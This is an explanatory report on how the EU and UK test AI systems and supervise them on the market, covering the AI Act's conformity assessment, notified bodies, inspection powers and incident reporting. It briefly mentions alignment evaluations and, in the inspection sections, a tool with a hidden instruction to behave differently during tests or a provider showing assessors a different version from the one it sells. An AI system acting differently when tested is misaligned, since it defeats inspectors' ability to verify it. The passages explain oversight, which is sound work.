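# National bodies for evaluating AI systems and supervising them on the market

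## Two government tasks: testing AI systems and supervising the market

Governments test AI systems to find out what they can do and how they fail. They also supervise the market, checking that the systems companies sell comply with the law and acting when they don't. Different bodies usually do these two jobs. Specialised government institutes test the most advanced systems and report their findings, while regulators supervise and can demand documents, order corrections, fine companies and take products off sale.

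The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests AI systems before and after launch and works with developers on stronger safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In November 2025 it published alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts against the intentions of the people using it, of three models from the American developer Anthropic. The institute tested one of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, as a snapshot from before its public launch, but had no power to stop the launch.

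In a hypothetical case of market supervision that follows the steps in EU law, a hospital complains that the AI software in a surgical robot misjudges where the instrument is. The national market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale, asks the manufacturer for its technical file, tests a robot in a laboratory and confirms the fault. It tells the manufacturer to fix it. If the manufacturer does nothing, the authority can order a withdrawal, which keeps robots still in the supply chain from reaching buyers, and a recall, which brings back those that hospitals already have. Switching off an AI system where it is also counts as a recall.

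Regulators have only just begun to supervise AI in this way. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, finished its first inspections under the EU's AI law in September 2026 (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). It checked for banned uses of AI in telemarketing and other industries.

### Market supervision grew out of product safety

The EU supervises AI through the system it built for products such as toys, lifts and radios. Before selling a product, the manufacturer compiles technical documentation, declares in writing that the product meets the legal requirements, and puts the CE mark on it to show this. For some products, an independent organisation must also check the product or the manufacturer's procedures. The product can then circulate throughout the EU. No government office approves each product before it goes on sale, but public authorities inspect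 products on the market.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) sets the rules for that last stage. Each member state must name one or more market surveillance authorities and give them enough money and competent staff. The authorities check documents and, where appropriate, test samples physically or in a laboratory. They can't check everything, so they must choose what to check based on risk, considering known hazards, a company's past record, consumer complaints and media reports. If the manufacturer presents a certificate from an accredited testing body, the authority must take "due account" of it, which still leaves room to disagree.

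Two further rules join the 27 national systems into a European one. First, for many kinds of product, someone established in the EU must keep the documentation and answer the authorities. This can be the manufacturer, the importer or an authorised representative. If none of them is in the EU, the company that stores and ships the goods must do this. Second, when an authority in one member state finds a product non-compliant, authorities in the others must presume the same unless one of them has reached a different conclusion through its own investigation.

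The arrangement is cheap and quick for manufacturers, and it depends heavily on their honesty and care. A coordinated check in 2026 gives some idea of how often sellers fail to meet even simple duties. Authorities looked at nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, and more than four in ten lacked legally required information, such as the name of a responsible person in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). The check did not establish how many of the products were dangerous, and it did not concern AI.

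### Evaluation institutes grew out of uncertainty about advanced models

Toy inspectors know what to check for because the law and technical standards set out the requirements. In 2023 nobody had a comparable list for the most advanced AI models. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, governments declared that the capabilities of these models were "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict. Setting up an institute to study them seemed a sensible first step.

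Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) trace how this came about in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, with about £100 million and dozens of researchers. The United States announced its own institute the same month, but it was much smaller, with $10 million and around a dozen staff by the autumn of 2024. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues treat these three as the first wave and found that each was a technical body inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. By October 2024 they counted seven jurisdictions with a comparable body, including the EU, whose AI Office differs from the others because it also regulates.

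The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute announced the two evaluations in November and December 2024. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a division of the Commerce Department, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported.

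The institutes cannot compel companies to give them access, so they depend on voluntary cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British institute. This was the first time the company had done so, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. A market surveillance authority can act without a company's consent, but it mostly does so after the product is already in use, which is late for dealing with a capability that nobody foresaw.

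### The terms that decide who answers for what

The EU's general law on AI is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. In July 2026 the EU amended it with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some rules and gave the Commission more to supervise. The definitions below come from the amended text in *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

An *AI system* is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and that developers can build into many different AI systems. For example, a chatbot is an AI system, and the large language model behind it is a general-purpose AI model.

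The distinction matters when more than one company is involved. Suppose a software firm uses another developer's language model to build a tool that sorts job applications, then sells the tool to a supermarket chain. The developer of the language model is the *provider* of a general-purpose model. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, since it developed the system and markets it under its own name. It would still be the provider if it gave the tool away or had paid a contractor to write it. The supermarket chain is the *deployer*, because it uses the system professionally. A person who uses an AI system only for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer.

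The sorting tool is also a *high-risk AI system*, the category with the strictest product rules. A system can fall into this category under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one, and a third party must assess the product. The software in the surgical robot is high-risk under Annex I. Under the July 2026 amendment, AI that serves only convenience or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

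The old model fits AI systems less well than toys because a provider may update an AI system every month, while a toy changes little after it leaves the factory. The Act therefore defines a *substantial modification* as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Small planned updates fall outside the definition, though deciding which updates are small will take some judgement.

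### From accreditation to inspection

Several public and private bodies are involved before a high-risk system reaches its users, and their names are easy to confuse. A laboratory that wants to assess facial recognition systems, for example, must first show that it is competent. Formal confirmation of this is called *accreditation*, and each country has a national accreditation body that grants it. The laboratory then applies to the *notifying authority*, the public authority that designates such laboratories and monitors them afterwards. Zenner (2024) notes in *The AI Act*, an inventory of the member states' duties, that a state may have its accreditation body assess and monitor laboratories. If the application succeeds, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. After this step, the laboratory is called a *notified body*.

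A provider of a facial recognition system can then bring its product to the notified body for *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. If the system meets them, the provider adds the CE mark and starts selling it. From then on, the market surveillance authority supervises the companies that sell and use the system, while the notifying authority oversees the notified bodies.

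Many high-risk systems will never be assessed by a notified body. Among the sensitive uses in Annex III, the Act currently gives notified bodies a role only for biometric systems, and some manufacturers of ordinary products may rely on technical standards instead of a notified body. No one outside the company therefore has to look at the CV-sorting tool until it is inspected after sale.

General-purpose models are outside this chain. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises them directly and can also test them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

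### The dates that matter

The Act applies in stages. Under its amended timetable, set out in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties of model providers began in August 2025, and fines for breaching them became possible a year later.

| Date | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | – |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for naming national authorities | Member states |
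| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against general-purpose AI models begins | AI Office |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III | Providers and deployers; mostly national authorities |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in the regulated products of Annex I | Providers and deployers; national authorities |

Summaries from before July 2026 give earlier dates for the last two rows. Zenner, for instance, gives August 2026 as the general date and August 2027 for regulated products, which was correct when he wrote. The European Union said it postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were to enforce the rules.

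Some high-risk systems can stay exempt from the new rules for longer than the table shows. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer could still be using an unchanged CV-sorting tool from 2027 well into the 2030s.

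### Where countries part ways

Countries disagree about who should test AI models and who may forbid them. Britain and the United States both have a testing institute, but for a time the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the British one early access to new models. It has since dropped that request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute can only advise a developer against a release. In the EU, a Commission spokesman, asked in September 2026 about incidents with OpenAI's agents, said the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

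A member state may name one market surveillance authority or several, but if it names several, one must serve as the *single point of contact* for the public, the Commission and other states. States have so far chosen very different kinds of authority. Italy picked its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre, Lithuania its communications regulator and Ireland a government minister, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. As of April 2026, that list had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those were provisional. A blank entry is weak evidence that a state has done nothing, since Denmark's was blank and Denmark has already carried out inspections.

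Even within the EU, there is dispute over which level of government should supervise AI systems. National authorities supervise most of them. The AI Office alone supervises those built into very large online platforms and, with exceptions such as regulated products, those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects one of these systems violates the law can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will take the case.

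## How an AI system is shown to comply with EU law before sale

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, its provider must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how the system works and ensure that it keeps logs. It must also give deployers clear instructions, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate, robust and secure. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment alone.

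EU legislators explained that choice in *Recital 125*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. They agreed that complex and risky systems called for a good procedure with outside assessors. But certifiers at the time had experience in product safety, and the legislators considered the risks of other AI systems to be different. The danger of a lift falling, for example, is unlike that of a CV-sorting tool turning away good applicants without anyone noticing. They therefore limited outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", to AI in regulated products and to biometric systems.

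Article 43(6) of the amended AI Act allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other sensitive uses in Annex III without a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

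Having the provider prove compliance is also practical, because the provider knows the system best and is legally responsible for it. The state keeps some control before sale by deciding who is qualified to assess other companies' systems.

### The provider checks its own CV-sorting tool

A software firm may first check whether its recruitment software is high-risk. Software that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into one format, can be exempt if the provider records its reasons and registers the software. Software that ranks applicants influences the decision, so it doesn't qualify for this exemption.

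For the CV-sorting tool, and for every other use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider follows *internal control*, the procedure set out in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, meets the Act's rules. It compares the technical documentation with each requirement. It also verifies that its development of the tool and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

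The firm has to establish, for example, whether its hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men and whether a recruiter can overrule it. Under Article 42, the tool is presumed to meet one of the data requirements if the firm trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where customers will use it. The presumption would cover a tool trained and tested on applicants to Spanish supermarkets if it were used there, but probably not if it were used in Finnish hospitals.

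The firm didn't build the language model inside its tool, so it can't answer every question about the tool alone. The amended Article 25 requires the firm and the model's developer to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Once the provider is satisfied that its system complies, it signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. It then adds the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally, and registers the system in an EU database. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide for providers, lists these as the last steps before sale. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that result from the system's learning after sale don't count if the provider planned and documented them at the start.

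### A notified body examines the biometric system

A remote biometric identification system compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A company might sell one to football clubs to spot banned fans at the gate. Whether the company needs a notified body depends on harmonised technical standards and on *common specifications*, which the Commission can write instead if those standards are late or inadequate.

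| Situation | Who assesses the biometric system |
|---|---|
| The provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Neither standards nor common specifications are available | A notified body |
| The provider has applied only part of a standard, or has ignored the common specifications | A notified body |
| The EU has published a standard with a restriction | A notified body, for the restricted part |

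A provider that follows a detailed standard has less to interpret, so its self-assessment is easier to defend. Without such a standard, the stadium company must follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can choose any notified body, but it must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another, which makes it harder to find a lenient one by applying to several.

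The notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation. Where its task requires it, the body gets full access to the data the company used to train and test the system, remotely if necessary. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and if the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters (the numbers learned in training) only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for the request.

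If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years and renewable after a reassessment. The company then signs its declaration, puts the CE mark on the system with the notified body's identification number beside it, and registers the system. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why, and the company can appeal. If the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

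After sale, the notified body audits the company periodically and can test the certified system again. The company must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

If the same company sells its system to the police, or to immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. For the EU's own institutions, their privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor, takes that role. This keeps sensitive files with public bodies, but the authority may later have to investigate a system it approved. The authority has this role only where the Annex VII procedure applies. Once suitable standards exist, a provider that follows them in full can choose internal control instead, even for a police system.

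A market surveillance authority can permit the use of a particular system while its assessment is under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, the police can start using the system and request permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

### The diagnostic device goes through one assessment under two laws

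A laboratory analyser that uses AI to look for cancer cells in tissue samples already needs assessment by a notified body under EU law on diagnostic devices. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the same body also checks the analyser against the Act, so the manufacturer does not need a second procedure. The manufacturer can build the Act's quality procedures into its existing quality system, and the analyser gets one CE mark. A product that falls under both a product law and Annex III follows the same route.

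Product laws differ in what they require assessors to examine. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the procedures for Germany's accreditation body, where they work, though the views are their own. Some procedures examine the product but not the company's quality system, and others do the reverse. They consider both checks necessary for AI. A single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or that nobody can fully explain, so assessors also need to know how the company handles changes and surprises.

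Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would fix one gap by making an assessment of the quality system compulsory, but create another by dropping the rules on examining the AI system itself. The final text adds the quality assessment and periodic audits, and also keeps the notified body's own tests and access to data.

Some product laws, such as those on toys, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) makes clear that the manufacturer doesn't lose this option merely because the product contains high-risk AI. To use the option for such a product, however, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and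 it can't do that until they exist.

Jacobs and colleagues found that the amendment left a gap. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, including some whose failure could kill. Because these devices need no outside assessment, the high-risk rules do not apply to the AI in them.

The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's assessment procedures because the Act overlapped with the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those developed for the AI Act. The machinery law already requires an outside assessor for machines whose safety functions depend on self-evolving machine learning.

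The analyser's manufacturer can't yet be sure which rules will apply. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where a product law protects people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's duties. EU legislators are also revising medical device law. In December 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that the revision could bring exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks, with new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks and could lose business if fewer are required.

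### How a state approves the assessors

A testing company applies to its country's notifying authority, stating which procedures it wants to carry out and for which types of AI system. If it has no accreditation certificate, it must supply other documents to prove its competence. Since the 2026 amendment, a list of codes defines the scope of each approval. Some codes refer to regulated products, some to biometric systems and some to the underlying technology, so a company approved for face recognition can't assess AI in medical devices unless its approval covers that too.

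Under Article 31, the company must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The company, its senior managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The company may, however, use an assessed system that it needs for its own work. It must have permanent access to enough staff who understand AI, data and the Act's requirements, and must take out liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. It needs the provider's consent to hire a subcontractor and remains fully responsible for the result.

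After the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states that it has approved a company as an assessor, they have two weeks to object if the company has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the approval is justified. Companies from outside the EU can become assessors only under an agreement between the EU and their country.

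The notifying authority continues to monitor notified bodies after approving them. If a body no longer meets the conditions or neglects its duties, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the approval itself if the member state fails to act. After a withdrawal, properly issued certificates stay valid for nine months if an authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The authority can extend that period, but it must ensure that wrongly issued certificates are suspended or withdrawn.

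The 2026 amendment made approval easier for companies that already assess medical devices or other products. Where the product law provides for it, they can send one application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. They also need only one approval under the AI Act, however many product laws they work under.

In the meantime, existing product assessors can also check AI if a state has already examined their independence and competence. According to a recital in the Official Journal, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. Article 43 gives assessors until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act, and the high-risk rules for products start in August 2028. If the power ends after 18 months, an assessor still waiting for approval would have to stop about six months before the rules apply, when manufacturers would need it most. But Article 43 sets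 only a deadline for applying, and a recital can't override an article, so an assessor that applied in time could argue that it may continue.

### Too few assessors and late standards

It is unclear how many notified bodies the AI Act has at the end of 2026. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation alone doesn't make a company a notified body, although Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* presented DEKRA's accreditation as official authorisation to assess such systems. In November, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reported that the TÜV companies had finished piloting their first joint certification programme for AI, which doesn't amount to notification either.

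Many countries were slow to set up the authorities that approve assessors. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine member states that had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Twelve had partly done so, and six had named neither. Germany's upper house cleared its implementing law only in July, and TÜV-Verband promptly called in *KI-MIG* for the new structures to be built quickly. The European Commission has planned guidelines on how states should approve assessors.

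In October 2025, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned of a shortage (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). After the EU agreed to postpone the rules, Team-NB still thought the time was too short. It expected that the approval of assessors might not begin until early 2027, leaving less than two years to approve them and for them to examine the devices. Team-NB's members have an interest in more time, but the sequence is hard to dispute, because assessors must be approved before they can certify devices.

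The standards are the other bottleneck, and their delay helped to postpone the high-risk rules. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC released a first draft, on quality management systems, for public comment in October 2025. A standard gives a presumption of compliance only after it is finished and the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

The two delays make each other worse. Without standards, the stadium company must go to a notified body, and so must a toy manufacturer that could otherwise have assessed its own product. The software firm can still assess its CV-sorting tool, but it has to work out for itself what counts as suitable data or adequate accuracy. The Commission could adopt common specifications if the standards organisations miss their deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable time. A provider could depart from these if it showed that its own solution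 was at least as good.

### Self-assessment and paid assessors

A firm that assesses its own CV-sorting tool has an interest in a favourable result. It may also make an honest mistake, since people who overlooked a bias while building the tool may well overlook it again while checking. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control has no equivalent to the periodic audits in Annex VII, although an AI system can perform worse or become more biased over time.

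Legislators justified self-assessment by saying that outside assessors lacked the right experience. A certificate from someone who doesn't know how to test a CV-sorting tool would be worth little and might falsely reassure employers. The provider also stays responsible, because a CE mark doesn't protect it from product liability claims. These are fair reasons to allow self-assessment for the first few years, provided inspectors check the providers' files later. The Commission also needs those inspections, because without them it will have little evidence on whether self-assessment works.

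Notified bodies are paid by the companies they assess, so one that often refuses certificates may lose customers to one that doesn't. The best-known warning is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French authorities stopped sales in 2010.

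The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the implant manufacturer PIP. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always announcing the visit in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act once there was evidence that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

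PIP deliberately deceived its assessor, and a state inspector who announced every visit might have missed the fraud too, so the case doesn't prove that fees made TÜV Rheinland lenient. It does show that checking procedures is of little use when nobody compares them with the product. The EU has since tightened medical device law, which now requires surprise audits at least once every five years.

The AI Act reflects part of this lesson. A notified body must do its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it, and it must tell other notified bodies when it refuses a certificate, so a provider can't hide the refusal by applying to another one. But Annex VII requires only periodic audits, none of which has to be unannounced, and lets the notified body decide whether to do further tests during them. A dishonest provider could show the assessor one version of its software and sell another. The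 unannounced audits under medical device law offer some protection against this for the cancer analyser. The stadium system isn't subject to those audits, so if its notified body misses the switch, the market surveillance authority has to find it.

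## What a market surveillance authority can do after sale

Once an AI system is on the market, the market surveillance authority looks for faults that nobody found before sale. Its powers come from the AI Act and from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on product inspections, which Article 74 of the Act extends to AI systems.

### Faults that appear only in use

Suppose the CV-sorting tool misreads an unusual date format and wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000. If the provider tests it on 2,000 CVs before sale, it has only about an 18% chance of seeing the fault. After supermarkets have run 100,000 applications through the tool, it will have wrongly rejected about ten people. A larger test would catch this fault but could still miss rarer ones.

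AI systems also change after sale. The software firm updates its tool, the developer of the underlying language model releases a new version, or a customer starts using the tool for jobs nobody tested it on. Article 72 therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. Where relevant, they must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

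A public inspector, unlike the provider, has no stake in the result and can compare complaints about competing products. But the inspector usually steps in after the harm has begun, and an order to repair a hiring tool doesn't give rejected applicants the jobs they missed. Inspection after sale is therefore better suited to faults that harm a few people at a time than to ones that could harm thousands at once.

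### Documents first, source code last

An inspector will usually start with the documentation. Article 74 of the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full, entitles the authority to see all the documentation of a high-risk system and the data the provider used to train and test it, but only as far as the authority's task requires. Where appropriate, the provider can grant access remotely, for example through a programming interface that lets the authority's software query the data.

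The authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. This restriction probably does little to hinder an investigation of a biased hiring tool. The bias usually comes from what the model learned, so an inspector can discover more by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex than by reading the code. The code matters more if the inspector suspects a hidden instruction, such as one that makes the tool behave differently during a test.

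Article 74 doesn't mention the trained model or its parameters, although a notified body can request them as a last resort. To get them, an authority would have to rely on the general product law, which gives it access to embedded software where that access is needed to assess compliance.

That EU law also requires member states to let their authorities open investigations on their own initiative, enter business premises and inspect without warning. Authorities can buy samples under a false identity and take them apart to see how they work. They can inspect and sample AI systems remotely. An official could therefore subscribe to the CV-sorting tool as an invented retailer and feed it test applications. The test could also reveal whether the provider had shown its assessor a different version.

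These powers also apply to deployers, because Article 74 extends the product law to everyone the AI Act covers. The inspector can visit the supermarket chain as well as the software firm and see how recruiters use the rankings.

If something is wrong, the authority can order the company to repair the system, warn users, stop selling it, withdraw it or recall it. If a serious risk remains and nothing else works, the authority can require a website to remove content about the system or display a warning. If the website refuses, the authority can have access to the website restricted.

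The authority must give the company at least ten working days to comment before issuing an order, and the order must state its exact grounds and explain how to challenge it. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. Every measure must be proportionate, and member states can require a court's approval for some powers. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data when they no longer need it.

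### How the authority hears of a fault

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also count, so a provider that learns its hiring tool discriminates may have to report it.

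| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
| Death | 10 days after the company becomes aware |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after the company becomes aware |

These deadlines are the latest a provider may report. In most cases it must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects the system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and the details later. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. Otherwise, a quick patch could destroy the evidence.

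After receiving a report of a serious incident, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the European Commission of every such incident immediately, even if it has taken no action. For medical devices, reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on reporting by August 2025, but released only a draft for comment that September.

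Reports depend on providers noticing and admitting a problem. Complaints can reveal some of the problems that providers miss or don't report. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so a trade union can complain about a hiring tool. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't guarantee an investigation. The Commission has opened a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

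Rejected applicants rarely know how software ranked them against others. Article 86 helps a little by letting people significantly affected by a high-risk system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. But one explanation won't reveal a pattern, and finding patterns is more a task for equality bodies, data protection authorities and others that enforce fundamental rights.

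Article 77 gives these bodies access to information and documents created or kept under the AI Act. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had to request this material from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain missing documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone's rights were violated, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The authority must involve the body closely in the test.

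Under the new route, companies don't have to answer several authorities under the same Act. However, an equality body must wait for another office, which has to act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union limits this dependence by making clear that such bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

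### One hiring tool in five countries

Suppose that in 2028 a Spanish software firm sells a new CV-screening tool in Spain, Portugal, France, Belgium and Finland. Another company developed the underlying language model, so national authorities supervise the tool. A Finnish trade union complains that it ranks women lower if they have taken parental leave.

Any of the five national authorities could open the case, wherever the firm is based. Under Article 79, if the Finnish authority has sufficient reason to consider the tool a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the tool against all the requirements of the Act. If it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must also inform and cooperate with the equality body. The authority submits pairs of CVs that differ only in a year of parental leave, and the tool consistently favours the applicants who took no leave.

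If the cause may lie in the language model and its developer refuses to answer questions, the authority can turn to the AI Office once it has made every appropriate effort and still can't finish its investigation. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant. Authorities in other member states have the same time limit when Finland asks them for information that only they can obtain.

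The Finnish authority concludes that the tool breaks the rules, gives the firm a chance to respond, and orders it to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. If the problem extends beyond Finland, the authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states. The firm must correct every affected system it supplied in the EU, so a proper fix protects applicants in all five countries.

If the firm fails to act, Finland must restrict or ban the tool on its market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It notifies the Commission and the other member states of this provisional measure, with its evidence and the firm's arguments. Spain might object because its own test on Spanish CVs found no bias. The Commission then consults Finland and the firm, and decides under Article 81 whether the measure is justified. If it is, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures. Otherwise,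 Finland must lift its measure.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Finnish authority | None |
| Comments before the order | Software firm | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases |
| Correction, withdrawal or recall | Software firm | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days |
| Provisional ban and notice of it | Finnish authority | Notice without undue delay |
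| Objection | Another member state or the Commission | 3 months from receipt of the notice |
| Decision if there is an objection | Commission | 6 months from the notice |
| Restrictions in the other countries | Their authorities | Without undue delay |

If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must act. The Commission has six months from Finland's notice to decide, so an objection on the last day leaves it only about three months. A disputed case can take roughly seven months after the evaluation ends, including five weeks for comments and correction. For a practice the Act bans outright, other countries have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days to decide.

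While a dispute lasts, the tool may remain on sale in the other four countries. Under the 2019 product law, a product found non-compliant in one country is presumed non-compliant elsewhere, which may offer a shortcut. The AI Act doesn't explain how this presumption fits with its three-month period for objections, so a cautious authority might wait.

The Finnish authority may also need help to enforce its order against a firm in Spain. The Spanish authority must act on a well-reasoned request unless doing so would seriously disrupt its own work. If the two authorities can't agree on a language, each writes in an official language of its own country and arranges a translation of what it receives.

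In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) reported researchers' concern that relying on national authorities could lead to uneven enforcement. The procedure in Articles 79 and 81 reduces that risk once a capable authority has built a case, because its finding can take effect across the EU. The procedure doesn't help if all five authorities lack the staff to start a case.

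### A false classification and a lawful danger

A provider might register a hiring tool as not high-risk, saying that it only puts CVs into one format, while customers use it to rank applicants. Article 80 lets the authority examine that classification if it has sufficient reason to think the tool is high-risk. If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline the authority sets. The 15-day limit in Article 79 doesn't apply to this first order.

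A provider that doesn't comply in time faces a fine, and the authority can impose a provisional ban, as in the Finnish case. If the provider chose the wrong category to avoid the rules, it faces a fine for that too. An honest mistake is treated less harshly, but the authority may struggle to prove whether the choice was deliberate. The obvious places to look for evidence are the provider's registration in the EU database and the written assessment it must keep. The 2026 amendment shortened such registrations, so inspectors will rely more on requesting the assessment.

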